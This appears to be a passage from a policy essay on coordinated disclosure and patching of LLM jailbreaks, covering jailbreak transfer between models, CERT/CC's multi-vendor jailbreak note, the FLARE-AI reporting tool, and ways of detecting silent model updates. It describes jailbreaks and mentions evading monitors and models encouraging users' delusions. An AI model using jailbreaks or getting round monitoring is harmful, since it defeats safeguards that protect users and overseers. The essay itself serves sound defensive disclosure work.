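Safety training mattered a great deal. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples for some of the models and compared versions of the same base model trained on different examples. The correlation between these versions was only 0.558, lower than between separate training runs with the same safety examples. For hand-written jailbreaks, the correlation was much higher, at 0.821. The mismatch came almost entirely from another collection of prompts, and one of the two safety sets included training examples from that collection. This part of the experiment used a single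 mixture of text and three base models.

The study is good evidence that two products with the same base model and similar safety training will share many jailbreaks, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak in one should tell the makers of both. It is much weaker evidence about rival commercial models. The models in the study have at most one billion parameters, and they all have the same architecture and nearly the same safety training. Companies use their own safety data and put classifiers in front of their models, so the carry-over between their products could be well below 58.7%.

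The model that labelled the answers also missed many refusals. By its count, the 150 models answered 52.8% of the jailbreak prompts, but a human check reduced the estimate to 27.8%, so some of the 151 prompts may have worked less reliably than that count suggests. The main comparison is better supported, because two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and still found that models with the same base model agreed more.

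In the experiment, the most effective jailbreak technique on one model was still the most effective in 67% of comparisons after a second round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new training run on the same text. A developer that trains a replacement model from scratch therefore can't assume that the old model's worst jailbreaks will also be the new model's worst.

### Rivals and other vendors in software

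Software vendors share flaws too, usually because their products contain the same component. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) estimates how this affects the time to patch. A vendor that shares a flaw with any other vendor, even one in a different market, risks the other patching first and showing attackers where the flaw is. The paper calls this the disclosure threat and estimates that it brought the patch about 24 days sooner. If the other vendor sells a competing product, customers can also compare the two and punish the slower one. This competition effect brought the patch 52 days sooner on average. Vendors with larger sales also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for each additional 10% of sales.

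The day counts come from an early conference version of the study and reflect how slowly vendors patched at the time. The journal version, *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues, 2010), also found that rivals and non-rivals with the same flaw affect how fast a vendor patches.

But competition doesn't always speed up patches. Jo (2024) studied web browsers, which are free to users and make money from advertising, in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*. Browser makers released patches faster when fewer companies held more of the market, although the benefit shrank if one company became too dominant. Many people also use chatbots without paying, so the browser result may be as relevant to AI as the earlier one.

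### Whether shared flaws press AI developers harder

The case for stronger pressure is that a shared jailbreak makes developers easy to compare. If a researcher publishes a prompt that worked on five chatbots and four of them now refuse it, journalists will ask the fifth company why its chatbot doesn't. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak each leading model allow a similar comparison across many attacks. Competition should create the most pressure to fix prompt injection, because the customer is the victim. A business choosing an assistant to read its email has a reason to prefer one that ignores hidden instructions.

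The threat of disclosure probably works less well for AI models than for software. A software patch reveals a flaw because attackers can compare the old code with the new. When a developer retrains a classifier on its own servers, outsiders see no code, so attackers learn nothing they can use against a competitor. If one developer quietly fixes a shared jailbreak, its rivals are therefore in no more danger than before.

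Customers may also discourage fixes. If one company fixes a shared jailbreak with a crude filter that blocks harmless requests, some of its customers may move to a rival that hasn't fixed it.

A developer can also use its rivals as an excuse. Anthropic answered one claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 by saying that nearly all language models have the same weakness, and another by saying that older models matched the reported behaviour. Both points may be correct, but any company whose models have the same flaw could make them. Similarly, under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a cyber jailbreak could score lower because a competitor's equally capable model has the same flaw.

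This makes some sense. If attackers can switch between five equally capable models, the first company to fix a jailbreak prevents almost no harm, because attackers move to the other four. The last company to fix it prevents nearly all the remaining harm.

Whether a shared flaw strengthens or weakens the pressure to fix it depends largely on how the public assigns blame. Suppose five developers share a jailbreak that would bring any one of them 10 units of bad press if it were alone, and a fix costs each company 4 units. If newspapers blame each company as much as they would if it were alone, each bears 10 units and all five fix the flaw. If the unfixed companies instead split the 10 units equally, each bears 2 and none of them gains by fixing. But after three companies have fixed it for some other reason, the remaining two bear 5 units each, and fixing becomes worthwhile for both. When blame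 is split, pressure on a few large developers could therefore be enough to get the rest to fix the flaw, but without it the whole group might do nothing.

### Reporting one flaw to many developers

A researcher who wants several companies to fix a jailbreak has to tell them all, but an NDA with one may forbid telling another. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three accept anonymous reports, and nine allow the finder to publish. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields and sort flaws into incompatible categories. Most record the model's name but not its version or the product through which the researcher accessed it, and developers say they need those details to fix a flaw.

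Disclosure pressure comes from a flaw being published or about to be, but only two of the twelve reporting systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, have a question about this on their forms. The organisations that receive reports told the researchers that this information is critical for deciding what to handle first.

The comparison also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, a researcher can spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations. Many researchers tell only one company.

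The tool, FLARE-AI, replaces those forms with one. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, since possessing such material can be a crime. Otherwise it requires six details and offers up to 30 fields in all.

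FLARE-AI turns the reporter's answers into a machine-readable report. It then suggests recipients, including security agencies, incident databases and the developers of the models the reporter named. The reporter chooses which of them receive the report, or downloads it and sends it directly. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

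One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure between vendors. CERT/CC's staff review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it warrants action. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish a notice about the flaw. CERT/CC's role is what could create pressure, because somebody still has to set a publication date after a report reaches ten companies.

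FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. In tests, security researchers had used it to report real flaws they had found earlier. Its developers had no results on whether it led to faster fixes and listed this as future work.

Telling more companies at once would give them all the same start date, making slow ones easier to identify. It would also make an embargo harder to keep, since each additional recipient could leak the method.

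### What vendors told CERT/CC

CERT/CC has already coordinated a case of this kind without FLARE-AI. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots with almost identical wording. One affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The other affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their reach across companies made them more dangerous.

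It notified five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X (for Grok) on April 8. It published the note on April 25, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days' warning.

Only DeepSeek's reply appears in the note. The company wrote on March 27 that it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a weakness in the system's architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first technique, although the note's description names DeepSeek among the affected services. According to the note, CERT/CC had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, has no entry.

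Yet the note also reports that some vendors had responded and changed their services to block the jailbreak, though it doesn't name them or say when. If several had done so by April 25, that would be a fairly quick response to a shared deadline. The six blank entries are equally consistent with companies seeing no reason to answer for a problem everyone had. A neutral body had named the companies and published on a known date, but readers still couldn't tell which of them had acted.

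### Sharing between the developers themselves

Developers can also warn each other privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the flaws the agreement covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the signatories and describes the agreement as narrow in scope.

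About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, under rules designed to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. This seems to conflict with what the FLARE-AI researchers found, but both could be true, because the exchange is confidential and a survey of public reporting systems wouldn't detect it. The Forum doesn't say how many jailbreaks members shared, how soon after learning of them, or whether anyone fixed a flaw as a result.

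If the exchange works well, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member could in effect report it to all of them. That would save time, and a developer that had received a warning couldn't plausibly claim ignorance later. But the public doesn't know which companies received which warnings, so outsiders can't hold a slow company to account. Members also have a commercial reason to withhold findings that would help their rivals more than themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that the present agreement leaves some obstacles.

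The agreement doesn't cover the whole industry either. The Forum planned a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of leading models. Until they join, a jailbreak can keep working on the models of a company that nobody has warned.

### Open-weight models

DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral run their own chatbots and have also released open-weight models. They could change the chatbots after CERT/CC's warning, but not the copies of their models that other people had downloaded. For flaws in those copies, disclosure can only put pressure on the developer to fix the next release and on the companies that host the current one to address them.

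Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can retrain it to stop refusing, so a determined attacker with the right hardware has little use for a jailbreak. Jailbreaks matter more in products that other companies have built on the model, because users of those products can't retrain it. Carnegie Mellon's researchers warn that a flaw in one model can spread to dozens of such products. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that if a product's maker did more safety training with the same examples, most of the reliable jailbreaks would still work. Training with different examples could change which ones work, although hand-written jailbreaks would probably carry over.

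Old copies that stay in use after a fix make immediate publication harder to justify. Suppose a jailbreak does 1 unit of harm a week while secret and 3 once public, and publication brings a fixed release after 10 weeks instead of 30. If everyone moves to the new release immediately, publication and secrecy both lead to 30 units. If a quarter of the use stays on the old version, the total over a year is 61.5 units with publication and 35.5 with secrecy. A private report with a believable deadline reduces the total to 20.5 units, provided that it also gets the new release out in 10 weeks and the method stays secret afterwards. For open-weight models, the researcher may have to threaten to publish details that would still do harm after a fix.

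Hosts are easier to pressure because they control copies that many people use. A company that runs the model for customers can put a classifier in front of it or switch to the new version. A site that distributes the files can add a warning or stop offering the old release. FLARE-AI lets reporters send findings to hosting platforms, and Hugging Face, which distributes many open-weight models, helped develop it. But a popular model may have dozens of hosts, so the blame is divided among more companies than when it falls on a few large developers. Each host also knows that customers who dislike its new filter can run the same model elsewhere.

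## Unannounced model updates and the missing record of fixes

CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots gave the dates when it warned the companies but no date for any fix, so time to patch can't be calculated from it. A software vendor reveals the date of a fix when it releases a patch for customers to install. The developer of a hosted model can change a classifier on its own servers without telling anyone.

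The ChatGPT training-data leak shows how uncertain the date of an unannounced fix can be. OpenAI could have blocked the published prompt on any day between the private report and early December 2023, when journalists noticed the change, so the patch took anywhere from zero to about 95 days. That range is too wide to show whether OpenAI acted immediately or only after publication, a distinction that a study of disclosure pressure has to make.

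### What developers announce

Developers publish a system card when they launch a model, and some list later changes in release notes or a changelog. Some model names contain a date, which suggests that the model behind them won't change, while others, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, refer to whichever version is current. Companies sometimes announce a change to a single safeguard, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, but they choose which changes to mention.

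Even a developer that gives a model a dated name promises, at most, to keep the same weights. It can still retrain a classifier, rewrite the system instructions or route some conversations to another model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add that a company might quietly serve a compressed version to save money, or a lighter model when demand is high.

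Some changes are accidental, so a developer's own log of changes may be incomplete too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before they were detected, and that they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

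*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of changing model behaviour, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer directly. The researchers asked each question plainly, then again with the jailbreak that users had voted the most popular on a public website. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and then 96%.

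A famous published jailbreak lost more than half its effect on GPT-4 within about three months, but almost none on the other OpenAI model tested. Publication may not explain the drop, because GPT-4 had become more reluctant to answer in general. It answered 21% of the questions without the jailbreak in March and 5% in June, and its response rate on an opinion survey fell from 98% to 22%. The March and June versions also had separate dated names, so this wasn't strictly a silent update.

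Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger change in a model whose name stayed the same. In early October 2025 they tested gpt-5-chat-latest in 14 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, with users who showed signs of delusion or mania or were drawn to conspiracies and pseudoscience. They compared the results with another team's mid-August test of the same endpoint (the address at which a company serves a model). In August, harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, outweighed helpful behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed over the same period, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the shift.

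This looks like a fix for a safety failure, and it followed a summer of alarming press reports and lawsuits. But two tests can't show which day the behaviour changed, or whether it changed in one step.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface, which researchers normally use, as on the ChatGPT website. The website can pass sensitive conversations to a different model, and researchers have no way to test that routing at scale. A fix dated through the programming interface may therefore have reached website users at a different time.

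More frequent tests can date a change more precisely. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for over four months to 189 endpoints run by ten companies. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely first words, which shift slightly with almost any change to the model. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models run by hosting companies, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

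Fewer than a quarter of endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return these probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts where the model is about equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words, so that even a tiny change to the model makes one much more likely. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry about the host Together AI redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes by comparing large samples of a model's text, suggests that developers share the work of monitoring through community-run observatories.

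These cheap monitors would probably miss the most common kind of jailbreak fix, which is to retrain a classifier in front of the model. The classifier blocks harmful requests but lets "x" through, so the answer to "x" doesn't have to change. Finding no changes at OpenAI therefore doesn't show that OpenAI kept its safeguards the same. A monitor can also flag a software upgrade that has nothing to do with safety.

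### How cloud services record their fixes

Cloud services are the closest software comparison, because the vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers and customers have nothing to install. Microsoft (2024) admits that providers used to disclose such flaws only when customers had to act. A 2019 CVE programme rule supported this practice by allowing a CVE number for a cloud flaw only if customers or other companies had to act (Microsoft, *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update*, 2022).

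The security company Tenable objected that customers were "entirely beholden to the cloud providers to fix reported issues", according to TechTarget. Tenable also said that Microsoft had appeared to accept its findings as critical, then reclassified them as a "best practice recommendation" in the last days before disclosure.

In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install. Security Point Break (2026) counted eight such CVEs in May 2026, all for services that Microsoft runs itself. Customers can filter them out, according to SecurityWeek.

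Such a record can still lack important dates. *CVE-2026-41105 (GCVE-0-2026-41105)* (2026), a Microsoft record copied by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, gives the type of weakness, a link to Microsoft's advisory, the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" and the date Microsoft last updated the record. A reader can't work out from these how long Microsoft took to fix the flaw. The vendor also decides which flaws are critical, and an AI developer could do the same for jailbreaks.

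Outsiders can sometimes work out when a server's owner fixed a flaw, even without the owner's help. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, studied nearly 160,000 website flaws that volunteers had reported through a public platform between 2015 and late 2017. Almost all of these flaws let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Anyone can repeat the original test, by hand or with a program, to see whether the code still runs.

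Website owners took over seven months on average to fix a flaw after the platform notified them. They fixed about 14% of flaws within three months, and at least 19% were probably still open. Volunteers could publish a flaw after 90 days if the owner hadn't acted, so visible fixes and a deadline clearly weren't enough to make most owners hurry. But many owners may never have seen the notice, and most of the flaws were minor. Jailbreak fixes are harder to date, mainly because a single test can't settle whether a jailbreak still works, as it can for a website flaw.

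### Dating a jailbreak fix from outside

To detect an unannounced fix, a researcher would need to send the same set of requests that use the jailbreak repeatedly, with the same settings. The same judge would then have to mark every answer by the same rules. The judge can make mistakes, as long as they are the same before and after the fix.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts and the developer's fix reduces this to 2%. The number of attempts the researcher needs on each side of the change is roughly

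*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 − 0.02)² ≈ 134.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the test wrongly finds a change in an unchanged model one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a real fall of this size four times in five. A slightly more exact formula gives 138, so a reasonable target is about 140 attempts before the fix and 140 after. The researcher would expect around 14 successes before and three after.

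It takes far more attempts to detect a fix when an attack rarely succeeds. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,050 attempts before the change and as many after it, so the dates of fixes are hardest to establish for the best-protected models.

The researcher could date the fix to the day by making 140 attempts a day, but on an unchanged model the comparison would give four or five false alarms over a 90-day embargo. The researcher should therefore wait to see whether a fall lasts. In their daily monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that persisted for at least four days. Making 20 attempts a day is cheaper, but the researcher could then date the fix only to within about a week, the time needed to collect 140.

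Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested this kind of measurement on two small open-weight models that he had deliberately changed by further training. He first compared two samples from the same model, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. When his automatic judge labeled 600 answers again, 98.5% of the labels were the same.

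However, the smallest shift his set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points, at the same significance and power as above. The set would probably have missed a fall from 10% to 2%. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many requests. A model tends to treat rewordings of one request alike, so 140 different requests can detect smaller shifts than 20 versions each of seven requests.

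Whether a flaw appears can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, then asked it questions about gaining resources or influence for itself. When the model reasoned before answering, it looked no different from a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A developer that lengthens its model's default reasoning could therefore seem to have fixed a flaw that would return whenever a customer turned reasoning off.

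The researcher could find out what changed, as well as when, by also testing unpublished rewordings of the jailbreak, unrelated jailbreaks and harmless requests on the same subject, and by using a second account.

| What the daily results show | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The published prompt fails but the rewordings still work | The developer blocked the published text |
| The prompt and its rewordings fail but unrelated jailbreaks still work | The developer fixed this technique |
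| Every jailbreak works less often | The developer released a stricter model or safeguard |
| Harmless requests on the subject fail too | The developer imposed a broad block |
| Only one account sees a change | The developer restricted that account |

### Obstacles for the tester

A researcher who makes 140 attempts a day to get harmful answers looks like an attacker. Developers monitor for such behavior, and a ban could end the daily tests before the developer fixes the flaw. Opening more accounts to get around a ban adds to the legal risk the testing already carries.

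A researcher can attract less attention by checking daily with harmless prompts and sending harmful ones only after those checks detect a change. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) recommend using their method to trigger closer investigation in this way. But the harmless checks would miss a change to a separate classifier, so the researcher would still have to send some harmful probes on a schedule. A government institute such as AISI could run all these tests with the developer's permission, although it would then depend on the developer to provide the right system. OpenAI once gave AISI a misconfigured version of its safeguards.

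A company could also recognise the monitoring requests and keep giving the old answers only to those. Chauvin and colleagues think this would not be worth the risk, because getting caught would hurt the company's reputation more than the undisclosed update. Companies can also obstruct monitoring in more ordinary ways. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens (word fragments) from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes one-token checks through OpenRouter impossible. The researchers were testing every hour, so they could place the change between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC.

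Publishing the probes lets others check the result, but it also lets the developer block those exact strings. The researcher can keep some probes secret until the series ends and then publish them if that is safe.

### What silence does to the pressure

When developers update models without announcing it, they can most easily hide a delay in fixing a flaw if the flaw is private and they control who may discuss it. Anyone can retry a public jailbreak and post a screenshot showing that it still works. Usually only the person who reported a private one can test it again, and an NDA may forbid them to publish the result.

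Suppose a developer loses 4 units by fixing a jailbreak a week sooner, and loses 10 units in bad press if outsiders prove it delayed the fix by a week. If they can prove the delay only 30% of the time, the average loss from waiting is 3 units, so the developer waits. If they can prove it half the time, the average loss is 5 units, so the developer hurries. Better monitoring can thus increase disclosure pressure even if the bad press from each proven delay is no worse.

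Unannounced fixes also take away the reward for being quick. If companies don't disclose their fixes, customers can't tell one that fixes a jailbreak in two days from one that takes two months, so they can't prefer the faster one.

On the other hand, a silent fix doesn't point attackers to the flaw as a software patch can. The developer can also act without first preparing a public explanation. If the fix is only partial, or rivals' models have the same flaw, an announcement would show attackers where to look.

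This is a good reason to withhold the method, and perhaps to delay the announcement, but not to keep the dates secret forever. When a developer fixes a jailbreak, it could give the date to an independent body that same day, and the body could publish the date a few months later without describing the jailbreak. Attackers would learn almost nothing, and the public could see how long the fix took.

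### What a public record would need

A useful register of fixes would hold more than two dates, because a developer can meet a deadline by blocking one phrase.

| Entry | Why the register needs it |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and means of access | A website and a programming interface can behave differently |
| Date of the private report and date of publication | Readers can tell which start the time to patch uses |
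| Date and kind of each change to the model or safeguards | A quick temporary block doesn't pass for the lasting repair |
| Success rates before and after, with the judge and number of attempts | Readers can see how much of the flaw remains |
| Name of whoever ran the tests | The developer's own claims stay separate from outside checks |
| Results on later versions | An old jailbreak may start working again |

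Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard and warn every affected developer at the same time under a limited embargo. It would then publish aggregate figures, including the time to fix for each model. CERT/CC is the nearest existing equivalent, since it already warns several vendors at once and decides when to publish. But it can't make companies respond, and six of the companies in its 2025 jailbreak note had given it no statement.

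Recent laws require developers to report some events, but mostly after something has gone badly wrong. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. Illinois will require reports within 72 hours starting in 2028.

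A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has misused it would probably fall outside all three duties. Reports made under those duties go to officials, who needn't publish them individually. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but retraining a separate classifier probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. The European duty requires the information closest to what a register would hold, because it covers the remedy as well as the incident. If it also covered confirmed universal jailbreaks, the AI Office would hold the two dates for each one and could publish them once the details were safe to release.
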